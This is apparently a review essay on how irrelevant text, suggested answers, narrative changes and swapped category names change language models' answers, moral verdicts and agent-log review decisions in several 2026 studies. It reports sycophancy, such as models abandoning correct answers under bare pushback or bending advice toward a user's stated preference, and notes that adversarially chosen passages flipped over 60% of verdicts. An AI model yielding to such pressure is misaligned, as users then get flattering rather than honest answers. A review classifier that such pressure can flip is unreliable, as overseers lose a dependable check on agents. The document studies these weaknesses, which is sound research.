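Pseudo-words are an artificial distraction, so Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with random tokens, random web pages, and a conversation in which it had already answered 20 other questions from the benchmark. All three also changed the model's answers. The earlier questions produced the highest Instability, perhaps because they look most like the task. Pseudo-words caused the worst degradation on MMLU-Pro but the mildest on SimpleQA, so no type of distraction was the most harmful on both.

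The questions affected by each type of context partly overlapped, with an average correlation between types of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. GPT-5.4 is therefore vulnerable to several kinds of irrelevant text on some questions, though another model may not be vulnerable on the same ones.

Labelled examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) asked models whether portraits were real or AI-generated, then asked again with different examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 6.8% of its verdicts, compared with 1.5% when the same prompt was repeated. GPT-5.5 changed 11.4% and 9.1% respectively, so most of its changes were ordinary variation between runs.

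As few as ten tokens of pseudo-words changed some answers. Longer contexts generally degraded answers more, up to a point that depended on the model. Degradation in GPT-5.4 kept rising up to 10,000 tokens, while in GPT-5.5 it levelled off after 100. Length also affected which questions changed. For GPT-5.4, the changes at 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those at 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those at 10,000. Testing with a short irrelevant passage is therefore a poor predictor of which questions will fail after a long one.

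### Reasoning and training

Working through the problem before answering helps considerably. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to think step by step, its Worst-tail Degradation fell from 19.7% to 6.4% on MMLU-Pro and from 22.7% to 3.7% on GPQA. It fell less on SimpleQA, from 11.8% to 7.6%, probably because reasoning can correct calculation errors more easily than errors of recall. A low reasoning setting, which used about 130 extra tokens per question, also brought GPT-5.4 close to GPT-5.5. Raising the effort from medium to high did not reduce the degradation in either model. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made few calculation errors but still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

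These gains are larger than those Romanou and colleagues found when they damaged the wording of the question itself. Pseudo-words leave the question intact, so a model that works through it has all the information it needs. Reasoning can also make answers worse if the distractor looks relevant. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), models trained to reason mentioned irrelevant objects in images more often than the base models did, especially in their wrong answers.

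Zhang and colleagues tested published intermediate versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to see when the instability arises. They used MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, and directly read the probability the model assigned to the correct option. Instability appeared during pretraining as the model became more capable. Fine-tuning on example conversations then raised it substantially, while accuracy changed only modestly. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each of many pairs, raised it again. Between the base and finished versions of two other models, Worst-tail Degradation rose from 13.7% to 21.3% in Qwen3.5-9B and from 24.5% to 40.7% in Gemma 4 12B.

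Part of this increase may come from the measure itself. If later training makes a model's probabilities more extreme, the same small disturbance can move the probability of a borderline answer further. Flip rates would help separate the two explanations, because they count only changes in the top answer.

### When a suggestion is evidence

Unlike nonsense, a suggested answer can be a good reason to change one's mind. Suppose a model choosing between two teams gives billing a 60% probability and engineering 40%. A colleague who chooses correctly between these teams 80% of the time says "engineering". The odds of billing against engineering become 60 × 0.2 to 40 × 0.8, or 12 to 32. Billing's probability falls to 27%, so the model should switch. If the model had started at 95% for billing, the same suggestion would have lowered that to 83%, and it should keep its answer.

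A test that counts every changed answer as a failure would therefore penalise some correct reasoning. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes "unsupported yielding", in which a model abandons a right answer after a user objects without offering new information, from "rational updating", in which it corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. According to the paper, suppressing unsupported yielding can weaken rational updating.

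The right response also depends on the instructions. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models misleading passages with a tempting wrong answer. On one type of passage, models given an ordinary prompt answered correctly 57% of the time, chose the tempting answer 29% of the time and abstained 12% of the time. When the prompt told them to stick to the passage, they answered correctly 7% of the time, chose the tempting answer 15% of the time and abstained 78% of the time. The second prompt required them to abstain on that type of passage, so the drop in correct answers doesn't mean that the models had become less reliable.

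Even where switching would be wrong, flip rates are hard to compare between models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a flip as the result of how strongly the suggestion pushes the model towards another answer and how far ahead the original answer was. A low flip rate may therefore reflect a large lead rather than resistance to the suggestion, so the paper compares suggestions on questions where the lead was about the same.

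The most recent evidence on frontier models supports this caution. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested eleven of them with opposing opinions and with bare challenges to their answers. The models most swayed by one kind of pressure were not generally those most swayed by the other. Effects were several times larger on questions where a model was close to undecided, but in the most affected models, about half of the effect came from questions they had answered with certainty.

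Typed decision models are also more vulnerable to text aimed at a particular answer than to neutral text. In *JevOut* (2026), neutral passages changed 2% to 8% of correct verdicts across four systems, while passages written to suggest a specific wrong answer changed 16% to 22%. Jev had the lowest rate for neutral passages, at 2.2%, not far above the maximum of 1.33% that Sun and colleagues found when they only repeated their questions. Searching through up to 64 passages per decision changed more than 60% of the verdicts in every system. That figure describes what a determined attacker could achieve, and ordinary irrelevant text would change far fewer verdicts.

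### Resistance as a measure of confidence

*CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) uses this susceptibility to detect answers that are likely to be wrong. Many models report high confidence whether or not they are right. CaliDist asks a question, then asks it again with distractors that favour the options the model rejected. If the model's responses are unstable, CaliDist lowers the reported confidence but keeps the original answer.

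The method has three types of distractor, all of which suggest an answer. An assertion presents a rejected option as fact, for example by attributing it to Wikipedia or an expert. A probe is a question about whether that option could be the answer. Sample corruption inserts the claim into the case. For example, if the task is to decide how two sentences relate, it might add "This sentence contradicts the premise" to the second one.

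The prompts for assertions and probes instruct the model to rely on its own reasoning rather than the hint, and include worked examples in which the hint is misleading. The model therefore has little reason to treat the hint as evidence. Sample corruption is more questionable as a distractor because it alters the text the model has to judge.

Let p be the model's original confidence and p′ⱼ its confidence in whatever answer it gives under distractor j, out of k distractors. CaliDist computes

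μ = (1/k) Σⱼ 1[verdict j differs from the original] × p′ⱼ

δ = |p − (1/k) Σⱼ p′ⱼ|

The first quantity, μ, is high when the model often switches answers and is confident in the new ones. The second, δ, is the shift in average confidence. The raw reliability score is (1 − μ) / δ, with a tiny constant added to δ to prevent division by zero. CaliDist rescales this score to a value λ between 0 and 10 and multiplies p by 1 / (1 + exp(−β(λ − α))). For each task, it uses 200 labelled cases to set the rescaling and the values of α and β.

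Jawad and Caragea illustrate the formula with α = 2 and β = 1, without the rescaling. A model that starts at 90% confidence and barely reacts to the distractors stays at 90%. If it mostly keeps its verdict but its average confidence drops to 40%, then δ is 0.5, λ is 1.8 and the final confidence is about 41%. If it switches almost every time and is 95% confident in the new answers, λ is 1 and the final confidence is 24%.

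The tests covered seven classification tasks, including topic labelling, paraphrase detection and multiple-choice reasoning, and six models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma 3 4B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Answers that did not change under the distractors were right more often, and accuracy was often above 80% or 90% where μ was at most 0.2. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 23% to 7%. For GPT-4o mini, assertions reduced this error from 20.6% to 3.6% across three tasks.

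A smaller gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't prove that the distractors identify the wrong answers. If a model is overconfident everywhere, multiplying all its confidence scores by the same fraction also narrows the gap. AUC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one, is a better test because this multiplication doesn't change how the answers are ranked. For Qwen3 8B, CaliDist raised AUC on all four tasks reported, from 0.54 to 0.64 on the hardest and from 0.70 to 0.78 on the easiest. The distractors therefore add information, though the ranking remains far from perfect.

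Some of that information may have little to do with distraction. CaliDist always suggests the options that the model rejected, so the correct answer is among them only when the first verdict was wrong. A model that accepts true suggestions more readily than false ones will therefore switch more often in those cases. This makes the score more useful as a measure of confidence, but weakens the claim that it measures robustness to irrelevant information.

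CaliDist can also use the confidence given in a model's text output, so it doesn't need access to the model's probabilities. With this text-based confidence, assertions cut the average calibration error from 18.0% to 10.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 14.8% to 7.0% for Qwen3 8B. The error rose slightly for the two proprietary models, from 11.9% to 12.2% for GPT-4o mini and from 12.7% to 13.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

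Jawad and Caragea leave open whether much larger models would resist the distractors so well that the signal disappeared. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* suggests that it would not disappear entirely, since frontier models still give way, most of all on questions where they are nearly undecided. But a score based on resistance would also mark down some answers that the most affected models give with certainty, and each model would have to be tested to see whether those answers are more often wrong.

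## Moral verdicts under changes that should not matter

Many moral questions have no agreed answer, so a tester can't just count how often a model is right, but can check whether it gives the same verdict on the same conduct when something irrelevant changes. Three studies from the first half of 2026 did this. A high rate of changed verdicts is not enough to establish that language models have no stable moral values, although the studies' results seem to support that conclusion.

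### Unpleasant stories before a moral question

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short texts or images in front of moral questions. They took ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant items of each kind from psychologists' collections, where people had rated how pleasant each item was. In one unpleasant text, a foul-smelling drunk grabs your sleeve outside a train station. In a neutral one, you untangle an elaborate hairdo after a party. The researchers left out events such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from ordinary duties.

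The questions came from three sets. In the first, MoralChoice, the model chooses which of two actions it would take. The set has 687 clear cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide. The second set was 500 everyday situations from Norm Bank for the model to call good, acceptable or wrong. The third was 250 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly.

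Shaw and colleagues read the models' probabilities directly, so chance variation between sampled answers has little effect on the results. The table shows the average probability of the rule-following action in the clear cases and of the verdict "wrong" in Norm Bank.

| Model | Cases | No text (%) | Pleasant text (%) | Neutral text (%) | Unpleasant text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Clear | 97.5 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 95.5 |
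| Llama 3.2 3B | Clear | 96.2 | 74.0 | 75.1 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | Clear | 98.3 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Clear | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Norm Bank | 51.3 | 33.8 | 46.7 | 99.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Norm Bank | 44.2 | 47.5 | 51.7 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | Norm Bank | 56.2 | 34.6 | 43.1 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Norm Bank | 55.0 | 47.4 | 61.2 | 86.5 |

In the clear cases, results for three of the models barely changed. Llama's results fell 21 points after a neutral text and only 9 more after an unpleasant one, so most of the drop had little to do with mood.

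The ambiguous cases moved much more, by an average of 10 to 21 points in either direction. The mood of the text again made little difference. Qwen's probabilities shifted by 20.9 points after pleasant texts, 20.2 after neutral ones and 20.4 after unpleasant ones, so the presence of extra text explains nearly all of the effect.

Mood had the largest effect in Norm Bank, where the models judged other people's conduct. All four gave "wrong" a much higher probability after an unpleasant text. GPT-4.1's average shift on this verdict was 35 points, second only to Gemma's 48, although Shaw and colleagues describe it as consistently less affected than the other models.

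On the Reddit posts, the models' verdicts did not shift in a common direction. After an unpleasant text, the probability of a verdict that the poster was solely to blame rose from 8% to 12% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 55% to 37% for Qwen. Images had weaker effects than texts. In the clear cases, unpleasant images shifted the judgements of three small vision models by only 0.8 to 3.1 points.

Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context didn't reliably help. In the clear cases with unpleasant texts, the average shift fell from 1.4 to 1.1 points for GPT-4.1 but rose from 30.7 to 32.1 for Llama.

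### Shifted probabilities and changed verdicts

None of these figures is a flip rate, but an average probability sometimes limits how many verdicts can have changed. With two options, a verdict breaks the rule only if the probability of the rule-following action is below 50%, which is at least 50 points short of 100%. If that probability averages p across cases, the share of verdicts that break the rule is at most 2(1 − p). For GPT-4.1 in the clear cases, p was 0.986 after unpleasant texts, so at most 2.8% of its verdicts broke the rule.

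We can infer much less from Llama's average of 66%. The model might have given the right action a probability of 66% in every case, which would change no verdicts, or it might have been certain of the right action in two-thirds of cases and certain of the wrong one in the rest.

Gemma's 99.7% is easier to interpret. After an unpleasant text, the model would have condemned nearly every situation in Norm Bank. Without the text, it gave almost half of its probability to "good" and "acceptable", so many verdicts must have changed, unless it had been close to evenly split on most situations.

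Some of Llama's fall in the MoralChoice averages may come from a tendency to choose by position. Shaw and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the two probabilities. If extra text strengthens this tendency, the average moves towards 50% even if the model has not become any more willing to break moral rules.

### Small edits and a change of narrator

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports flip rates for verdicts on 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum. Four models chose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post gives too little information. Each model judged every original post three times, and its most frequent answer became the reference verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash then edited the posts.

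Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added a remark about a topic such as the weather. Narration changes retold the post in a different voice. Persuasion cues added a line that favoured or blamed the narrator.

| Model | Flips after surface edits (%) | Flips after a change of narration (%) | Flips after persuasion cues (%) | Posts where three identical runs disagreed (%) |
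|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| All four | 7.5 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 8.3 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use the last column as their noise floor and conclude that the 7.5% flip rate for surface edits is within it. But for GPT-4.1 and Claude, the flip rate is above the model's own floor. The floor is also too high for this comparison, because it counts a post as unstable if any of three identical runs differs, while the flip rate compares one new run with the majority of three. If a model's runs vary between two verdicts, a single rerun would differ from the majority only one-third to two-thirds as often as three runs would disagree. A comparable floor would therefore be about 1% to 3% for GPT-4.1 and 4% to 9% for DeepSeek. Surface edits thus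 seem to have a small real effect on GPT-4.1 and Claude, and perhaps none on DeepSeek.

The 24.3% for a change of narration is well above any of these floors, but it combines two rewrites, only one of which changed the narrator. That rewrite retold the post in the third person, about "the main person", and flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The other kept the first person but removed the forum's slang, so that "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" began "Am I at fault" instead, and it flipped 21.3%.

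Both rewrites used new evaluation prompts and category names, which can change moral verdicts by themselves. For the first-person version, models also had to judge who was at fault, rather than whether the poster was "the asshole" as in the original, and a person can be at fault through an honest mistake without being an asshole. The 6-point difference between the two rewrites is a better but still rough guide to the effect of third-person narration.

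### Whether it matters who tells the story

The narrator's identity doesn't change what happened, so in one sense it is morally irrelevant. But a model has only the account to go on, and the narrator's identity affects how much that account should be trusted. If a woman writes that her brother shouted at her for no reason, a careful reader will wonder what the brother would say. The same claim is more credible from an outside narrator, who has no stake in the quarrel.

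If models reasoned this way, a neutral retelling should on average help the person who wrote the post, because it would make their favourable claims more credible. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a net shift against the narrator. Across both rewrites, 1,852 verdicts flipped from clearing the narrator to blaming them, and 1,254 flipped the other way. This would fit a model that is more lenient towards people when they are the ones asking, which would be a bias rather than a sound inference. But it is only weak evidence for that explanation, because the counts also include the rewrite that kept the first person and the effects of the new prompts.

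The retellings also lost information. In a story about whether to keep a gaming chair after a break-up, the poster's "ex" became "their partner". The instruction to use neutral language could also remove signs of remorse or anger. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts of all kinds, and both found the core conflict intact in every one. But one reviewer reported unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8, and their rate of agreement implies that they both flagged only one of the same posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that a change of voice can alter how responsible or deliberate someone seems.

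Narrative voice is therefore irrelevant only if the model has reason to take the account as accurate and complete. A fairer test would include that assurance in the prompt, keep the question and category names fixed, and change only the pronouns. Nobody has yet shown how many of the verdicts would still flip under those conditions.

### Persuasion cues

Persuasion cues flipped 10.8% of verdicts, only about 3 percentage points more than trivial edits did, but they pushed verdicts in a consistent direction. When the narrator reported that other people blamed them, the share of verdicts against the narrator rose by 4.3 points.

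Adding a line of self-defence such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, a man describes questioning his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models originally found no one at fault. When a claim of innocence replaced his closing question, three of the four blamed him, and Claude called him paternalistic.

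Some of these cues are evidence that a reader may reasonably take into account, such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", which is about the narrator's past conduct. Some edits also replaced existing text. One that added a self-justifying line removed the sentence "I felt bad for blowing up", and remorse can matter to a verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore don't treat every changed verdict here as an error. The change in the tea example is still hard to defend, because the man's opinion of himself is weak evidence about what he did.

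### How the model has to answer

Changes to the answer protocol, the format in which a model receives its instructions and gives its verdict, produced the largest flip rates. On unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers usually set a model's role, changed 22.5%. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models when nothing changed, but moving the instructions flipped 39% of its verdicts, compared with 11% of Claude's.

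Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that protocols matter more than anything else they varied, but they tested protocols on a different mix of posts from the set used for the edits. The protocol sample had equal numbers of four verdicts, as given by GPT-4.1, so only a quarter of its posts had "other party at fault" as their starting verdict. That verdict was by far the most stable, and it made up 55.6% of the models' answers in the full set. The protocol sample therefore contained many more fragile cases, which raises its flip rates. The system-message version also shortened the category definitions.

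In another protocol, the models received only the post, with no instruction to judge it. GPT-4.1-mini then sorted their free-form replies into the five verdicts, and 55% of these verdicts differed from the original ones. About a fifth of the replies contained no verdict, and the share that blamed only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. Much of the disagreement may come from the sorting. On 59 replies, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with one human rater 48% of the time and with the other 56%, while the two raters agreed with each other 68% of the time. Agreement was much higher on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator.

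Only 35.7% of the study's verdicts matched across three protocols, but that figure appears to include these free-form replies. When the models had to pick a category, their verdicts agreed across all three protocols in 59% to 68% of cases. Reasoning before answering raised agreement only slightly, from 67.8% to 69.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, and from 58.6% for DeepSeek V3 to 61.3% for DeepSeek R1, its reasoning version.

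### Order, length and small talk in conversations

In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 moral-advice conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. They used 100 everyday dilemmas and 100 that an AI agent might face, each with one consideration for an action and one against. In one dilemma, a person on a tight budget has to decide whether to buy sweatshop-made supplies for a charity event.

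Simulated users gave both considerations in one message or split them across two, in either order. Some also said which action they preferred, and some added a remark about the lovely weather or a new fact relevant to the decision. Every conversation ended with "So what do I do?" Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the final advice on a nine-step scale from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do). Its ratings exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time.

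The remark about the weather had almost no average effect, with mean changes ranging from −0.027 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +0.007 for Claude. Relevant facts moved the average by up to 0.66, so the models were not ignoring all new material. Claude responded least to these facts. In the dilemmas for AI agents, a new reason to act moved its average by only 0.15.

Other changes had larger effects. Reversing the order of the two considerations changed whether models advised for or against the action in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting them across two messages did so in 10% to 24%. The models tended to favour whichever consideration came last, but the average effect was significant only when the considerations came in separate messages.

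A user's stated preference moved the average advice of GPT-5.4 Pro and the two Gemini models by 0.04 to 0.13 towards that preference, but had no significant effect on Claude. Tennant and colleagues argue that models also adapt their justifications to the user's view. A language model did detect more rationalising language when the user had stated a view, but it also detected some when the user had not, so some of this language probably comes from a general tendency to reassure people.

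### Why the two studies of distractors disagree

Tennant and colleagues conclude that models ignore irrelevant material, while Shaw and colleagues found shifts of 30 points or more. Model size explains part of the difference. In the clear cases with unpleasant texts, the average shift fell from 16.8 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 1.5 for the 32-billion version. But a larger model is not always more robust, since the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 shifted by 11.4 points and the 4-billion version by 3.3.

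The distractors also differed greatly in how unpleasant they were. A cheerful line about the weather is much milder than a paragraph about a drunk grabbing your sleeve, and unpleasant texts had the most consistent effects in the earlier study. Timing may also matter. Shaw and colleagues put the story before the question, whereas the small talk in the conversations came after the model had given some advice. Having its earlier answer in the context makes it easy for a model to stay consistent.

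The frontier models could reason and write at length, while the smaller ones mostly had to reply with a single letter. Reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because Qwen3 4B shifted by 5.3 points after unpleasant texts with reasoning turned on and by 5.0 without it.

The choice of measure may matter most in ambiguous cases. Tennant and colleagues report the average change with its sign, so opposite shifts cancel, while Shaw and colleagues also report the average size of the change regardless of direction. After neutral texts, GPT-4.1's probabilities in ambiguous cases moved by an average of 10.2 points in either direction, but the overall average rose only from 68.3% to 69.5%. On a scale from −1 to 1, that net change would be about 0.025, nearly the same size as the largest effect of small talk in the conversations. GPT-4.1 would therefore look robust here if judged by the signed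 average, the measure that made the frontier models look robust.

This can't explain the Norm Bank results, where GPT-4.1's average probability of "wrong" rose by more than 31 points. The conversation study included no unpleasant distractors, so it doesn't show whether frontier models would resist them.

### From changed verdicts to unstable values

The argument that models lack stable values is roughly that a model with stable values would give the same verdict after a morally irrelevant change, so a model whose verdict changes has no stable values. Tennant and colleagues defend a similar inference about reasoning, comparing a model that reverses its moral advice to one that outputs 3 + 1 = 4 but 1 + 3 = 5.

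Several of the changes may be relevant to the verdict. Like the narrator, a user's stated preference can affect what advice is right. In one dilemma, a couple is considering surrogacy, and what they should do surely depends partly on what they want. The order of considerations can also carry information, because people often save the point that matters most to them for last. Tennant and colleagues note that order could hint at the answer a user wants. A model that follows such a hint may be sycophantic, which is a different fault from having no values.

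Even a small change in a question can alter its meaning. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, tested the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time to "Should I pull the lever?" and 99% of the time when asked whether pulling it is morally permissible. These questions differ, because an act can be permissible without being what one should do. The answers also rarely contradicted each other, because 69% of the replies to the first question were refusals or gave no clear answer. The reasoning models o3 and o3-mini answered yes at least 86% of the time in every version of this problem. Their answers varied more on whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. o3-mini answered yes 2% of the time when the prompt only named the problem and 71% of the time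 when the prompt described it.

The stories about the foul-smelling drunk and the untangled hairdo are the most plausibly irrelevant. But in both, "you" have just had the experience, and the MoralChoice question that follows is what you would do. In one reasoning trace, Qwen3 4B was predicting how a person would behave when it considered whether the user might be in a bad mood and how that could affect the decision. In Norm Bank, the story was in the system prompt, so the model may have answered in the role of someone who had just had a bad time. The story is irrelevant to right and wrong under either reading, but the shift is then weaker evidence of how the model judges outside the role.

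A verdict can also change by chance. The flips after a change of narration are too frequent to be explained that way. But Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation only once, so they didn't measure how often verdicts change when a conversation is repeated unchanged. Although they used the least random setting, they acknowledge that the models can still vary. The rating model also makes mistakes. Some of the 13% to 22% of reversals after a change of order may therefore be noise, although chance alone wouldn't favour the consideration that came last. Measurements of chance variation can also go out of date. Himmelreich sent the same prompt to the same version of GPT-4o nine days apart, and its rate of yes answers fell from 30% to 14%.

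Many of the cases were borderline, which is the most serious difficulty for the argument. If a person's values leave a dilemma evenly balanced, a trivial influence can tip the decision without any change in those values. The comparison with arithmetic fails here because 3 + 1 has one right answer, whereas Tennant and colleagues chose dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree.

The flips are concentrated in doubtful cases. In the study of Reddit posts, the predicted flip rate was 15–25% on posts where a model nearly always gave the same answer in identical runs, and 35–55% on posts where its answers varied. Reasoning models rechecked their conclusions on many of the same posts. Where a model rechecked under all three protocols, its verdicts agreed 38% of the time, compared with 76% where it never rechecked.

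Flip rates also depended on the starting verdict. "Other party at fault" flipped 8.9% of the time, "everyone at fault" 50.6% and "no one at fault" 54.0%, although van Nuenen and Sachdeva also give 30.2% for "no one at fault". These rates would imply an overall flip rate of at least 18%, but the study reports 12.4%, so their ranking is more trustworthy than their size. Many flips were modest, such as a move from blaming the other party to blaming no one. About 58% of flips, or roughly 7% of all edited posts, reversed whether the narrator was to blame.

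Even when either answer to a dilemma is defensible, it would be a fault for a model to firmly advise acting and then, on the same facts, firmly advise against it. A model that finds the dilemma evenly balanced can say so, and the scale in the conversation study has a midpoint for such advice. Tennant and colleagues don't say how many of the reversals were from firm advice one way to firm advice the other.

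The best evidence for the argument comes from the clear cases in MoralChoice, where the added text was irrelevant, chance played little part and one action was plainly better. In these cases, Llama 3.2 3B lost 30 points after unpleasant texts, Gemma 3 27B lost 11 and GPT-4.1 lost little more than 1. This suggests that some models' judgements are unstable, though Llama's result may partly reflect a preference for one answer position. GPT-4.1's preference for following basic moral rules seems quite stable, at least when it chooses an action for itself. But it judged other people much more harshly in Norm Bank, so this stability doesn't extend to everything it judges.

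### The situationist reading

Shaw and colleagues interpret their results through situationism, the view that circumstances explain moral conduct better than character traits do. Its defenders point to experiments in which pleasant smells or loud noise affected whether people helped others. Applied to models, the view suggests studying how a model judges in a particular setting instead of looking for values it holds in every setting.

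The practical advice is to control which details the model sees. For example, a developer could collect the facts in a separate step and pass only the core ones to the model that decides. But someone has to choose which facts are core, and if a model chooses, the same weakness may affect its choice. In counselling, where Shaw and colleagues urge particular caution, distressing details are often core facts themselves.

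Some critics of situationism question the experiments. Others say that traits can depend on circumstances, so that someone may be reliably patient when rested and reliably short-tempered when tired. The Norm Bank results fit this second reply fairly well, since all four models became harsher after unpleasant texts. This pattern is stable and predictable, but a developer wouldn't want it.

The philosopher Micah Lott argues that virtue is a skill that takes long practice, so experiments in which most people fail show only that it is rare. Shaw and colleagues suggest a parallel for models. If people in the training text seldom behave well after a bad experience, a model that has learned to predict likely behaviour will reproduce that pattern. If so, better training could correct the fault without changing the situations in which people use the model. The study doesn't test this explanation,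 and Shaw and colleagues take no side in the debate about human character. They also warn against concluding that models have character traits in the way people do.

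## Changing the names and order of the categories

Many models change their decisions when only the names or the order of the categories change. Sensitivity to names and sensitivity to order are largely separate problems that need separate remedies.

### Swapping two names

Sun and colleagues swapped the options' names in 1,200 questions about invoices, security alerts, customer conversations and logs of AI agents' actions. For the logs, the instruction is the statement "This trace requires human review". If a log shows that an agent refunded the same customer twice, the right option is the one defined as "A human should inspect this run", whatever it is called.

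| Version | Name for "No human attention is warranted" | Name for "A human should inspect this run" | Answer that preserves the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | no | yes | yes |
| Swapped | yes | no | no |
| Neutral, aligned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neutral, swapped | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the swapped version, a model that still answers "yes" has changed its decision, because "yes" now means nobody needs to check the log.

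Laya's flip rate was 76.9% with yes/no and 6.5% with 0/1. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, fell from 87.2% to 28.4% with yes/no but only from 83.7% to 83.2% with 0/1. The effect appeared in all four tasks, with yes/no flip rates ranging from 56.7% on customer conversations to 92.7% on invoices.

| Names | Laya: flips (%) | Laya: AUC, aligned | Laya: AUC, swapped | Jev: flips (%) | Open-Jev: flips (%) |
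|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes/no | 76.9 | 0.938 | 0.232 | 32.5 | 19.5 |
| false/true | 49.7 | 0.962 | 0.577 | 31.9 | 47.8 |
| absent/present | 47.8 | 0.945 | 0.543 | 15.2 | 24.1 |
| negative/positive | 48.3 | 0.826 | 0.758 | 4.2 | 23.4 |
| rejected/accepted | 45.8 | 0.908 | 0.636 | 13.8 | 8.2 |
| 0/1 | 6.5 | 0.942 | 0.924 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| A/B | 6.0 | 0.942 | 0.941 | 1.7 | 26.0 |

The yes/no swap reversed Laya's ranking. The model still separated most logs that needed review from those that didn't, but it attached the wrong decision to them. Reversing all of its scores would give an AUC of 0.768.

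After the false/true and absent/present swaps, Laya's AUC was close to 0.5. Laya may have stopped distinguishing the two categories, or it may have followed the names on some questions and the definitions on others, so that the opposite rankings cancelled out. The second explanation is plausible because the flip rate varied by task: swapping "absent" and "present" flipped 76.7% of decisions about agent logs but only 18.7% of those about customer conversations.

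Sun and colleagues suggest that yes/no and false/true have the largest effects because Laya produced those words during training. However, these pairs are also the natural replies to a statement such as "This trace requires human review", so swapping them makes the definition conflict with both the name and the instruction. Jev also flipped most on these pairs, although the researchers had classified them as familiar to Laya from training but not to Jev.

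### Jev, Open-Jev and random names

Jev's flip rate of 32.5% with yes/no is less than half Laya's but about 24 times Jev's own noise floor of 1.33%. The swap lowered Jev's balanced accuracy from 71.3% to 51.6%, close to guessing. Its AUC fell from 0.815 to 0.581, so its ranking was greatly weakened but not reversed.

Sun and colleagues propose that the two open models differ partly because they score options differently. Laya reads its score from a special marker token placed at the option. Open-Jev averages over all the tokens in the option, so when a one-word name is followed by a ten-word definition, the name directly contributes about one-eleventh of the average. This could explain why the yes/no swap flipped only 19.5% of Open-Jev's decisions.

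The false/true results fit this explanation poorly, since that swap flipped nearly half of the decisions in both models. Open-Jev was right only about 60% of the time before any swap. A model that tends to choose the same definition regardless of the case will rarely flip, so some of Open-Jev's apparent stability may come from ignoring the case. The comparison is also inexact because Open-Jev answered 600 extra questions whose definitions themselves began with "no" or "yes".

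To check that the flips were due to the meaning of the names, Sun and colleagues used random strings such as "xg6a6" and "e97ce". These behaved much like neutral names such as 0/1 and A/B. Average flip rates for random and neutral names were 6.9% and 7.9% on Laya, 11.7% and 14.8% on Open-Jev, and 2.0% and 1.9% on Jev. Accuracy before the swap was also similar, so the models could apply definitions reasonably well when the names gave no competing cue. But no name is neutral for every model. On Open-Jev, individual pairs of random strings flipped between 2.0% and 31.6% of decisions, and A/B flipped more than yes/no.

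### Renaming longer lists

Laya did much worse on questions with three to sixteen options. On 683 such questions, replacing the original names with letters changed 52.4% of its decisions and lowered accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%. Numbered names had nearly the same effect. Moving each original name to the next definition changed 79.7% of decisions and lowered accuracy to 15.5%.

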